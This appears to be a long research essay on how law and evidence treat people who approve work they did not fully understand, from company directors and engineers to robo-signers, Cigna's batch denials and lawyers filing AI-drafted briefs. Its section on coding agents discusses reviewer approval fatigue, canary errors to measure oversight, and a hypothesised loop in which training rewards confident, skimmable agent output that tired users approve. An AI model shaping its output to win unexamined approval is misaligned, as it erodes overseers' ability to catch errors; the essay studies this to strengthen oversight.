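A year earlier, a New Zealand judge had reached the opposite result and acquitted the directors of Feltex Carpets. They had also approved accounts that misclassified a debt, after a similar change in accounting standards and similar reassurance from experts. The judge thought it utterly unrealistic to expect directors to analyse the standards themselves. Justice Middleton agreed, but said that the Feltex decision depended on its own facts and on what the regulator had alleged. The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely. The best distinction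 is probably that ASIC asked the Centro directors to use knowledge they already had, whereas the New Zealand regulator wanted directors to acquire an accountant's expertise.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), Justice Middleton formally declared that Centro's chairman had broken the law, refused to excuse him and ordered him to pay a share of ASIC's costs, but did not fine or ban him. According to Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Godfrey*, another judge later relied on the same duty in a case about directors who did not understand the relevant finances, although the courts have never specified how much financial literacy a director needs.

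In March 2026 the same court considered ASIC's case against eleven former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over their handling of money-laundering risks. Two of the executives had admitted breaches before the trial. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that the directors thought it unreasonable to expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. Justice Michael Lee criticised this argument because a board can control how much information it receives. Even so, he cleared all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026).

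He also discussed directors who use AI to digest their board papers. *AI and board reporting*, published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes him as saying that the ways of reading might change, but that understanding what managers provide remains "a core function of a board". He was open to boards using AI to reduce information overload, provided that they use it transparently and adopt formal policies for it. The case was about money laundering, so these remarks did not decide anything, and no Australian court has yet ruled on a director who read only an AI-written summary.

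The two executives who went to trial were much closer to the problems and fared worse. Among other things, the former chief executive had failed to deal properly with a consultant's report on weaknesses in Star's controls. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports that the court ordered him to pay $700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He and the former chief lawyer have appealed.

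### Executives who certify financial reports

American law uses checks more explicitly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders said they had not known what was in the books. Section 302, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify every quarterly and annual report.

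The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the wording in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). Executives make two of the statements only "based on" their knowledge:

- the report contains no untrue statement of an important fact and no misleading omission;
- the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results.

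The other statements have no such qualification. The executives certify that they have reviewed the report, are responsible for the company's controls, and have evaluated whether some of those controls work. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in the controls.

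The qualification tempts executives to stay ignorant, since one who knows very little can truthfully say that she knows of no errors. The unqualified statements remove much of that benefit. Under the U.S. Code, she must have designed the controls so that important information is "made known to such officers by others". If a regional manager hides a loss from her, she may not have known the report was false, but she still has to explain why her controls let him hide it.

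Section 302 resembles the view that reliable checks can replace understanding, because the executive is responsible for the checking system, not for understanding every figure herself. But the SEC decided that a report can follow accepted accounting principles and still fail to present the company fairly, just as a valid Lean proof can establish the wrong theorem. So the executive also has to judge whether the whole report gives investors an accurate picture.

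The SEC did not prescribe how executives should conduct their review, though it recommended a committee to decide which information is important enough to disclose. Many companies also collect certifications from lower-level managers. The head of a factory might certify its figures to a division's finance director, who certifies the division's figures to the chief financial officer. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) notes that section 302 does not apply to these lower-level signers. Their certificates may give the chief executive a reason to believe the report, but she remains responsible for it. The certificates are worth little if each manager signs only because the manager below has signed, since Hardwig's chain of trust then never reaches anyone who examined the figures.

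In the 2016 case *SEC v. Jensen*, a federal appeals court concluded that "a mere signature is not enough for compliance" (quoted in Simpson Thacher, 2016). Executives need a sufficient basis for believing that the report is accurate. According to JD Supra, the majority did not decide whether an executive is liable only if they knew, or recklessly ignored, that a certification was false. One judge would have required this. If his view prevailed, an honest executive who understood little of the report would be fairly safe from a charge of false certification.

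Section 302 requires only that the certifying executive has "reviewed" the report, but some practitioners advise clients to do much more. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* says that certifying executives need to have read and understood the entire filing, and should be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it. This is sensible advice for someone who may have to testify.

### Engineers who seal drawings

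Licensed engineers in the United States face a stricter rule. They may put their professional seal on a drawing only if they had "responsible charge" of the work. The model law that state licensing boards publish through their national council defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that an engineer who only reviewed finished drawings, without taking part in the design, was not in responsible charge.

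Under California's regulations, an engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers, for example about the choice of materials, the method of analysis or the building codes that apply. The answers have to show that the engineer made the decisions, or took responsibility for them, and knew enough to do so. The engineer doesn't have to persuade the questioners that every decision was the best one. Of the legal rules considered here, this one comes closest to defining understanding as the ability to explain the work without help.

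Engineers may still delegate a great deal. A junior colleague can calculate the loads on a beam and draw it, as long as the signing engineer directs the work and controls the decisions that matter. Nobody exercised that control at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same rods. During construction, the steel fabricator changed the design so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without working out the effect of the change.

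The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), a state appeals court rejected that argument and upheld discipline against both the project engineer and the engineer who had sealed the structural drawings. The connection was a critical part, and the custom had let each firm assume that the other understood it.

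Under the NSPE's interpretation, an engineer who asks an AI system for a complete bridge design and then spends a month checking it carefully would have no right to seal it. That seems too strict if the aim is understanding, because she could learn more in that month than by loosely supervising a junior team. The rule makes more sense as a way to simplify regulators' work, since people usually understand decisions they made themselves, and a board can establish who made a decision more easily than it can measure how well a reviewer understood it.

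### Officials who decide on other people's advice

Governments make too many decisions for senior officials to study each one. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence.

Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official who made a decision had to consider the evidence that justified it. An examiner could take the testimony, and subordinates could sift and analyse it. But a secretary who signed an order on a subordinate's word alone would not have met this requirement.

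The dispute continued for years, and the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary under oath about how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that he should never have been questioned about this. Justice Frankfurter compared officials to judges, who cannot be cross-examined about how they reached a decision.

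The 1941 ruling left the duty to consider the evidence in place but made a breach very hard to prove. If the Secretary had spent five minutes on a 10,000-page record, the agents would usually have had no way to prove it. There are good reasons for the rule. Without it, officials could spend much of their time testifying about old decisions, and many would sincerely overestimate how well they had understood them. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed officials to be questioned about their decisions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where they had left no formal findings and a court could not otherwise review the decision.

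Courts therefore mostly judge the written reasons and the record behind them. These can show that a decision was well founded, but they are weaker evidence that the signer understood it, because a human assistant may have written the reasons. AI weakens this evidence further, since it can produce a careful-looking explanation of any decision in seconds.

Centro's directors had no such protection. ASIC had to prove its case, but Federal Court of Australia procedure allowed its lawyers to cross-examine the directors. Justice Middleton also declined to assume that the directors had read or understood something when their own lawyers had deliberately not asked them about it.

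English law goes further than the 1941 ruling, because a minister need not consider most decisions at all. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant, not the minister, had made the decision. Lord Greene held that no minister could personally attend to so many matters. The civil servant's decision therefore counted in law as the minister's, and the minister had to answer for it to Parliament.

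Somebody still understood the decision for which the minister was accountable. The civil servant had considered whether to take the factory, so somebody could explain the decision to the minister, who could explain it to Parliament. Courts also make exceptions for especially serious powers. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have personally considered the 1973 order interning Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. A junior minister had made the order instead, so the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

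An Australian case suggests that an official letter may have no legal effect if no official made the decision it announces. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on a man's tax debt. The officer did not review the letter before it went out. The majority held that it did not contain a legally effective decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The ruling hurt the man, who had relied on the letter, and left the tax office free to demand the money. The dissenting judge worried that such rulings would leave people uncertain about when they could trust automated decisions.

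### European rules on automated decisions

European lawmakers have tried to prevent this kind of empty approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every loan refusal its software recommends.

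Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this would not work, because human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't require the reviewer to understand how the software calculates its results. A loan officer could meet them by studying an applicant's income and debts and reaching her own conclusion.

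Courts have taken a similar approach. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that its staff played more than a symbolic role in deactivating certain drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank employee's signature on the lending decision does not necessarily change that. The Uber ruling is especially useful to people in the livestock agents' position because the company had to produce evidence of real human involvement.

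Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able, as appropriate to the circumstances, to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

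Understanding a system's limits is different from understanding a particular piece of its work. A recruiter may know that her software often misjudges foreign qualifications but not why it ranked one applicant third. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the power to act. They warn, as Elish did, that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without real ability to prevent harm.

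No regulator has yet had to enforce Article 14. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges interpret the law, but not tools that draft lawyers' briefs.

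### How the rules compare

| Rule | What someone must personally understand | What they may leave to others | Evidence that courts or regulators use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Healey* | Basic accounting terms, and whether the accounts fit what the director knows | Bookkeeping, calculations, details of the standards | Testimony, board papers, obvious errors in the accounts |
| Section 302 | Enough to judge whether the report is fair, and how well the controls work | Gathering and checking the figures | The certification and the basis for it |
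| Responsible charge | The engineering decisions | Drawing and calculation under supervision | Records of control, answers to other engineers |
| *Morgan* cases | The evidence that justifies the decision | Hearing witnesses, sifting and analysing testimony | Written findings and the record, rarely questioning |
| *Carltona* | Usually nothing about the individual case | The whole decision, if a suitable official makes it | Proof that such an official made it |
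| GDPR Article 22 | The relevant facts about the person affected | The software's calculations | Proof that a reviewer had real influence |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits | Building the system, much of its technical monitoring | System design and documentation, with no enforcement yet |

In most of these regimes, the law reserves a particular judgement for one person, who must understand enough to make it. A director judges whether the accounts fit the company he knows, and a loan officer judges whether an applicant should get a loan. Other people or machines may supply almost everything that goes into the judgement. This supports the view that signers must understand the critical parts, although the law often identifies those parts by the signer's role as well as by how much harm an error could do.

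If the lawyer with the forty-page brief were held to the same standard as Centro's directors, she could have relied on a clerk for the citations, but she would have had to notice that the brief contradicted what her client told her on the phone. Her actual duties come from professional rules and, in American federal courts, from Rule 11. Scientists' duties come mostly from their journals' authorship rules.

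Responsible charge is stricter than the usual rule because the engineer must take part in the work as well as understand it. *Carltona* is more lenient, but only because an official who did consider the matter stands in for the minister. Neither exception gives much support to the view that liability is enough. A company may owe compensation for work that none of its managers understood, but when the law requires a named person to approve something, that person or an authorised substitute must usually have thought about it.

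Courts are much less consistent about proof. California's regulations let a board ask an engineer to explain the work, while the 1941 *Morgan* ruling usually prevents anyone from asking an official to do the same. Even where questioning is allowed, it tends to come after something has gone wrong. All seven Centro directors had relied on their advisers without thinking about the debts for themselves, and no court would have found out if the advisers had classified the debts correctly.

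## How often people approve work they have not understood

Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining it enough to notice a serious fault. Court judgments about a few signers can't show how common it is. The best evidence that people do it on a large scale comes from American mortgage companies, whose employees admitted to it under oath.

### Foreclosure affidavits signed in bulk

When homeowners in the United States stop paying a mortgage, the lender can foreclose, meaning take the house and sell it. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, the lender must go through a court. In many of these cases, an employee swore in an affidavit, supposedly from personal knowledge, that the homeowner had fallen behind. Judges routinely ruled on the documents alone, without a trial, so they depended heavily on what the employee knew.

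Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for the mortgage company GMAC. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, he testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000, and that neither he nor his team verified the information in them. Even if he did nothing else for eight hours a day, he had 60 to 100 seconds for each document. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said his training consisted of three days beside another team leader, with no written materials. He recognised his signature on the affidavit in that case but did not remember signing it. This is much less damaging than his admission that nobody on his team checked the facts, since even a careful person who signed thousands of documents would forget most of them.

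Other signers relied on colleagues or contractors. Beth Ann Cottrell, who worked for Chase, testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and trusted an outside company to have vetted it. Hardwig would not object in principle to relying on others, as long as someone at the end of the chain had examined the evidence.

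*Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), from the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), counted 809,000 documents that the bank's staff signed over two years. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Many employees testified that they relied on a system to make sure the documents were accurate, but none of them could describe it effectively. Staff in India verified the sums that borrowers owed, and the employees who testified could not explain how. Quality controllers concentrated on whether the name stamps were straight and legible. A vice president told one manager that the information was correct and that she only had to find the "Sign Here" sticker. The bank rated its staff partly on how many documents they processed.

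These figures are probably incomplete, because the bank withheld data and limited access to its employees. But the signers almost certainly didn't know whether what they swore was true.

It is harder to establish how often the unchecked documents were false. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve System, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision, covered 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 borrowers' files. It found that signers often had not checked the documents, but that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and the companies held the paperwork they needed to foreclose. The examiners found a limited number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. They chose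 many files by their own judgement and did not analyse full payment histories, so they could not estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful nationwide.

GAO's *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011) reports that companies halted foreclosures across the country in September 2010. That October, Bank of America reviewed its own court cases and announced that it had found no problems, but said it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. In February 2012, the government announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with Bank of America and four other companies.

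The regulators' findings suggest that most of the work can be correct even when people sign almost anything put in front of them. Most of these borrowers did owe the money. A careful signer would have mattered mainly in exceptional cases, such as the recent bankruptcy, where the debt on the form could be accurate but the foreclosure could still be wrong.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The mortgage employees approved paperwork that other people had prepared, whereas doctors at the health insurer Cigna approved refusals that came from software. ProPublica and another news organisation, The Capitol Forum, investigated the system in 2023 using internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. The software flags claims that don't match the list, and company doctors sign off on the refusals in batches.

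Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, they spent about 100 hours on all of them. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna disputed the 1.2-second figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit brought by patients. Cigna also stated there that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

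The judge dismissed the patients' main claim. By Cigna's account, he found nothing in their insurance plans that required the company to pay for the tests or prohibited such a system. He allowed other claims to proceed, including one that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

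Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, it does not prove that the refusals were wrong. Comparing a diagnosis code with a list takes very little time, and Cigna can argue that the medical judgement went into the list. That argument resembles the view that a reliable check can replace understanding, but it requires somebody to know how often the list is wrong for individual patients. Appeals were unlikely to reveal this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, or about 15,000 of the 300,000.

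In its refusal letters, Cigna also claimed more than that a code was missing from a list. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a letter, signed by a doctor, stating that his blood test was not "medically necessary". He would naturally assume that the doctor had considered his case.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

Testimony and company records show how people behaved, but not what would have made them more careful. Experiments can test what would, because the researchers know which of a machine's answers are wrong.

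Having an AI system explain its answers does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and people and AI together performed no better. In a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and explanations raise these rates to 90% and 50%. The reviewers now accept more answers of both kinds, but they are no better at telling them apart.

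Some kinds of explanation do help. Chen and colleagues (2023), a group that included some of the same researchers, found that showing people comparable examples improved their decisions enough that people and AI together did better than either alone. Showing them how much weight the system gave to each piece of information made no such difference. Lumbroso suggests that people could reason from the examples but had no way to check the weights.

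Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A source they could check, or an inconsistency they could notice, helped them tell the two apart. This suggests that a link to the buyer's email of 3 March would help the lawyer with the forty-page brief more than another paragraph on why the waiver argument is strong.

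People may not check work even when they can. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In Skitka's study, students often followed their automated aid when they could have checked it against the instruments.

A more forceful remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of design reduces overreliance, but that people like and trust it less. An organisation that lets its staff choose their own tools may therefore end up with a design that does less to reduce overreliance.

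All these experiments need questions with known answers so that researchers can count the errors people accept. They are therefore better evidence about factual mistakes than about matters of judgment, such as whether a brief leads with the right argument. Participants also don't have to approve similar work every day for years.

### Judges who overruled the score

Field data from Virginia avoid that last problem and show a different kind of failure. The ticked box in Lumbroso's example recommended an alternative to prison for nonviolent offenders whose risk score fell below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups should have been nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and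 their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation clearly influenced judges.

But judges didn't follow it automatically. *Judging Risk*, a study of the same system, found that only 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016. An approval rate alone, whether high or low, doesn't show how careful the review was.

Some of the disagreement looks thoughtful. Being young raised a defendant's risk score substantially, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges were often lenient with young defendants who were rated high-risk. They were pursuing a goal that the score did not measure. Other judges may have agreed with the recommendation but had nowhere to send the offender, since a large majority of those surveyed said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Some judges paid the score hardly any attention, including one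 who compared using it to going to a psychic.

A judge who ignores every recommendation responds to their content as little as one who follows them all. Without recorded reasons, nobody can tell thoughtful disagreement from habit. The same discretion that helped young defendants also produced the racial gap that Lumbroso describes. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence.

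In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strictly following the recommendations would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened sentences for young people. These results concern judges' decisions and can't show how well any judge understood a case.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

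AI coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and their users can grant it with one keystroke. Some developers in Wu and colleagues' survey admitted approving such requests without close review. The number of requests people approve is a poor measure of how often this happens.

Imagine that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful engineer refuses 18 of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 10 harmless ones. A colleague refuses 28 requests at random without reading them. Both have approved 972 requests, or 97.2%, but the engineer let through two harmful ones, while her colleague would let through more than 19 on average.

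The approval rate is (1 − e)g + eb, where e is the share of requests that are harmful, g is the chance that the reviewer approves a harmless request, and b is the chance that the reviewer approves a harmful one. Only b matters for catching errors, but when e is small, b has almost no effect on the approval rate. As agents improve and e falls, the approval rate becomes a weaker measure of how well users catch errors.

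Speed is also an ambiguous sign of whether someone understood the work they approved. Lumbroso points out that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the approver has already read the reasons. He defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning that the person would have said yes whatever the work contained. To detect one, an observer has to know whether the person would also have approved different content.

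Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer misses, which measures b directly. A small number of canaries can mislead, because a reviewer who misses one error in ten still has about a 12% chance of catching all 20 canaries (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The canaries also have to resemble real errors, since an engineer who notices a misspelt file name may still approve a command that deletes the wrong customer's data.

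Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for changes over time. Reviewers may be losing concentration if they take steadily less time but approve as much as ever, if they spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to being monitored. For example, an engineer who knows that her employer times her reviews can leave the window open while she does something else.

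### The argument that agents wear out their reviewers

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the design of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

They argue first that a person using an agent has to do her own task while also judging each action the agent proposes. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, and repeated permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which she stops paying close attention. She then relies on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

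Over time, a reviewer also loses practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The junior pilots on Air France Flight 447 were unprepared in this way.

The most original part of the argument is that training could reward approval that no longer reflects scrutiny. Developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. That would make the next round of users even less careful.

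This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues propose it as a potential feedback loop and haven't measured it. Much of their evidence on fatigue and lost skills comes from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and people's own reports. That evidence is better support for the claim that review gets worse with long use than for any estimate of how quickly it does.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Authorising those actions is harder, but that doesn't rule out adaptation. They accept more of a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but doubt that any interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified.

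A harder objection is that review could get worse while results get better. Suppose an agent makes harmful requests 2% of the time and its user catches 90% of them, so 0.2% of all requests are harmful and get through. If a newer agent makes harmful requests only 0.1% of the time, and its bored user catches 20% of those, the figure falls to 0.08%. Mitchell and colleagues' argument may be right about what her approval is worth without showing that she should go back to the older agent. Anyone who treats her approval as evidence that a person examined the work would still be mistaken.

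### When review works

Van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna used PXDX to refuse payment. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

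ProPublica presumably chose this case because the refusal was especially hard to defend, so the case can't show how often outside review succeeds. It is still a useful comparison because the facts about the patient stayed the same. The outside doctor had the expertise to interpret the record, enough time to read it, and the power to overrule the insurer. The second Cigna doctor may have had all three, but worked for the company that would have to pay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review work if they benefit from its approval.

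The foreclosure signers lacked several of these advantages. They had a minute or less for many documents. Some also lacked expertise. The Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts* describes depositions in which workers said they barely knew what a mortgage was, and some could not define "affidavit". A lawyer for homeowners gathered these depositions, so they may not be typical. Not everyone could refuse, either. A former vice president from an unrelated part of Bank of America testified that the bank had required him to sign.

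By contrast, Thomas Cox, a lawyer for one homeowner, needed only one affidavit and a day of questioning Stephan, who had signed it, to set off the national scandal. Cox had time to prepare, knew what an affidavit required, and could compare Stephan's answers with what he had sworn.

Gaube and colleagues require that a reviewer understand the work and have the power to act, and that the errors be detectable. Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. Cigna's doctors had medical training but could make little use of it in 1.2 seconds. Virginia's judges had full authority to disagree, but the state gave them a ticked box and left the score in the worksheets behind it. The collaborator was able to correct Lumbroso's disk-space tool because the draft made a claim about the code that anyone who could read the code could check.

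Some of Mitchell and colleagues' other proposals would help create these conditions. Software can check whatever doesn't require judgement, so people have fewer decisions to make. Agents can present related changes together instead of asking about each one. Employers can drop targets that reward volume, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI so they keep their skills.

One of the conditions is having enough time, and an organisation can test for it before anything goes wrong by dividing the hours available by the number of approvals it expects. An engineer who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. The lawyer who signed at five knew the law, could have refused to file, and had her client's emails to check the brief against, but she had only an hour to check it.

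## Legal filings: what the signing lawyer must know

In an American federal court, whether that hour was enough would depend mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one lawyer must sign every brief. Under Rule 11(b), whoever presents the brief to the court, by signing it, filing it or later arguing for it, certifies four things. The lawyer certifies them to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

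### What the signature certifies

Under clause (1), the lawyer with the forty-page brief certifies that she isn't filing it to harass the buyer, cause needless delay or drive up costs. An AI system can't settle this for her, because it depends on why she and her client want to file.

Clause (2) requires that existing law support her legal arguments, or that she have a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. She may therefore argue, even unsuccessfully, that a precedent was wrong, but she can't rely on one that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recalls the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

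Clause (3) requires evidence for her factual claims, unless she specifically identifies them as claims that further investigation will probably support. Under clause (4), the evidence must justify any denial of the buyer's factual claims, unless she makes clear that she is relying on belief or a lack of information. If an AI system invents a plausible detail to fill a gap in her client's story and she leaves it in, she breaks clause (3) even if her legal arguments are sound.

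The signing lawyer can't honestly certify that the law supports an argument if she doesn't know what the argument is, even though none of the clauses mentions understanding.

How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 listed factors including how much time the signer had, whether she had to rely on her client for the facts, and whether she depended on another lawyer. A lawyer who takes over a case the day before a deadline can reasonably do less checking than one who has had it for six months. But the standard is objective. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Aycock of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explains that courts judge a lawyer's conduct as of the moment of signing, and that good faith does not protect a lawyer whose inquiry was unreasonable. A lawyer who sincerely trusted her AI system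 can therefore still break the rule.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court placed this duty on the lawyer who signs. A lawyer had signed court papers on behalf of his firm, and a judge had ordered the firm to pay half of a $100,000 sanction. The Court held that judges could sanction only the lawyer himself. Justice Scalia wrote that a signer can't leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner to decide whether the paper is sound, because his signature represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". This is the closest the law on Rule 11 comes to requiring signers to understand what they file.

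A 1993 amendment to Rule 11 reversed the result for firms, which now share responsibility for their lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. That gives the people who set deadlines a reason to care about violations, but the signer still has the personal duty. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Will (2026) took the same approach under the Delaware Court of Chancery's own Rule 11, holding that counsel can't meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

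Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. The opinion advises lawyers on professional conduct but doesn't bind courts. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of hundreds of contracts may test the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the originals, then rely on it for the rest without reading every contract. But before submitting anything to a court, she has to review the AI's analysis as well as its citations. She must correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any failure to mention controlling authority.

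The English High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde* (2025), where it heard two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a homeless man's claim for housing. In the other, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if somebody else did the research. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against such errors, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had.

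### The record of failures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

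The number of cases Charlotin logs has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He logged 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring its total to about 200, though late additions could raise the figure. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and says there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

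That is good news about invented citations, but less informative about other errors. Charlotin counts only what judges have written about, not every fake citation or use of AI. A nonexistent decision is easy to notice because an opponent looks for it and finds nothing. If a real decision doesn't support the point, the judge may simply reject the argument without wondering who wrote it. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists fabricated citations as the most common type of error in cases up to December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, but the true order could be different.

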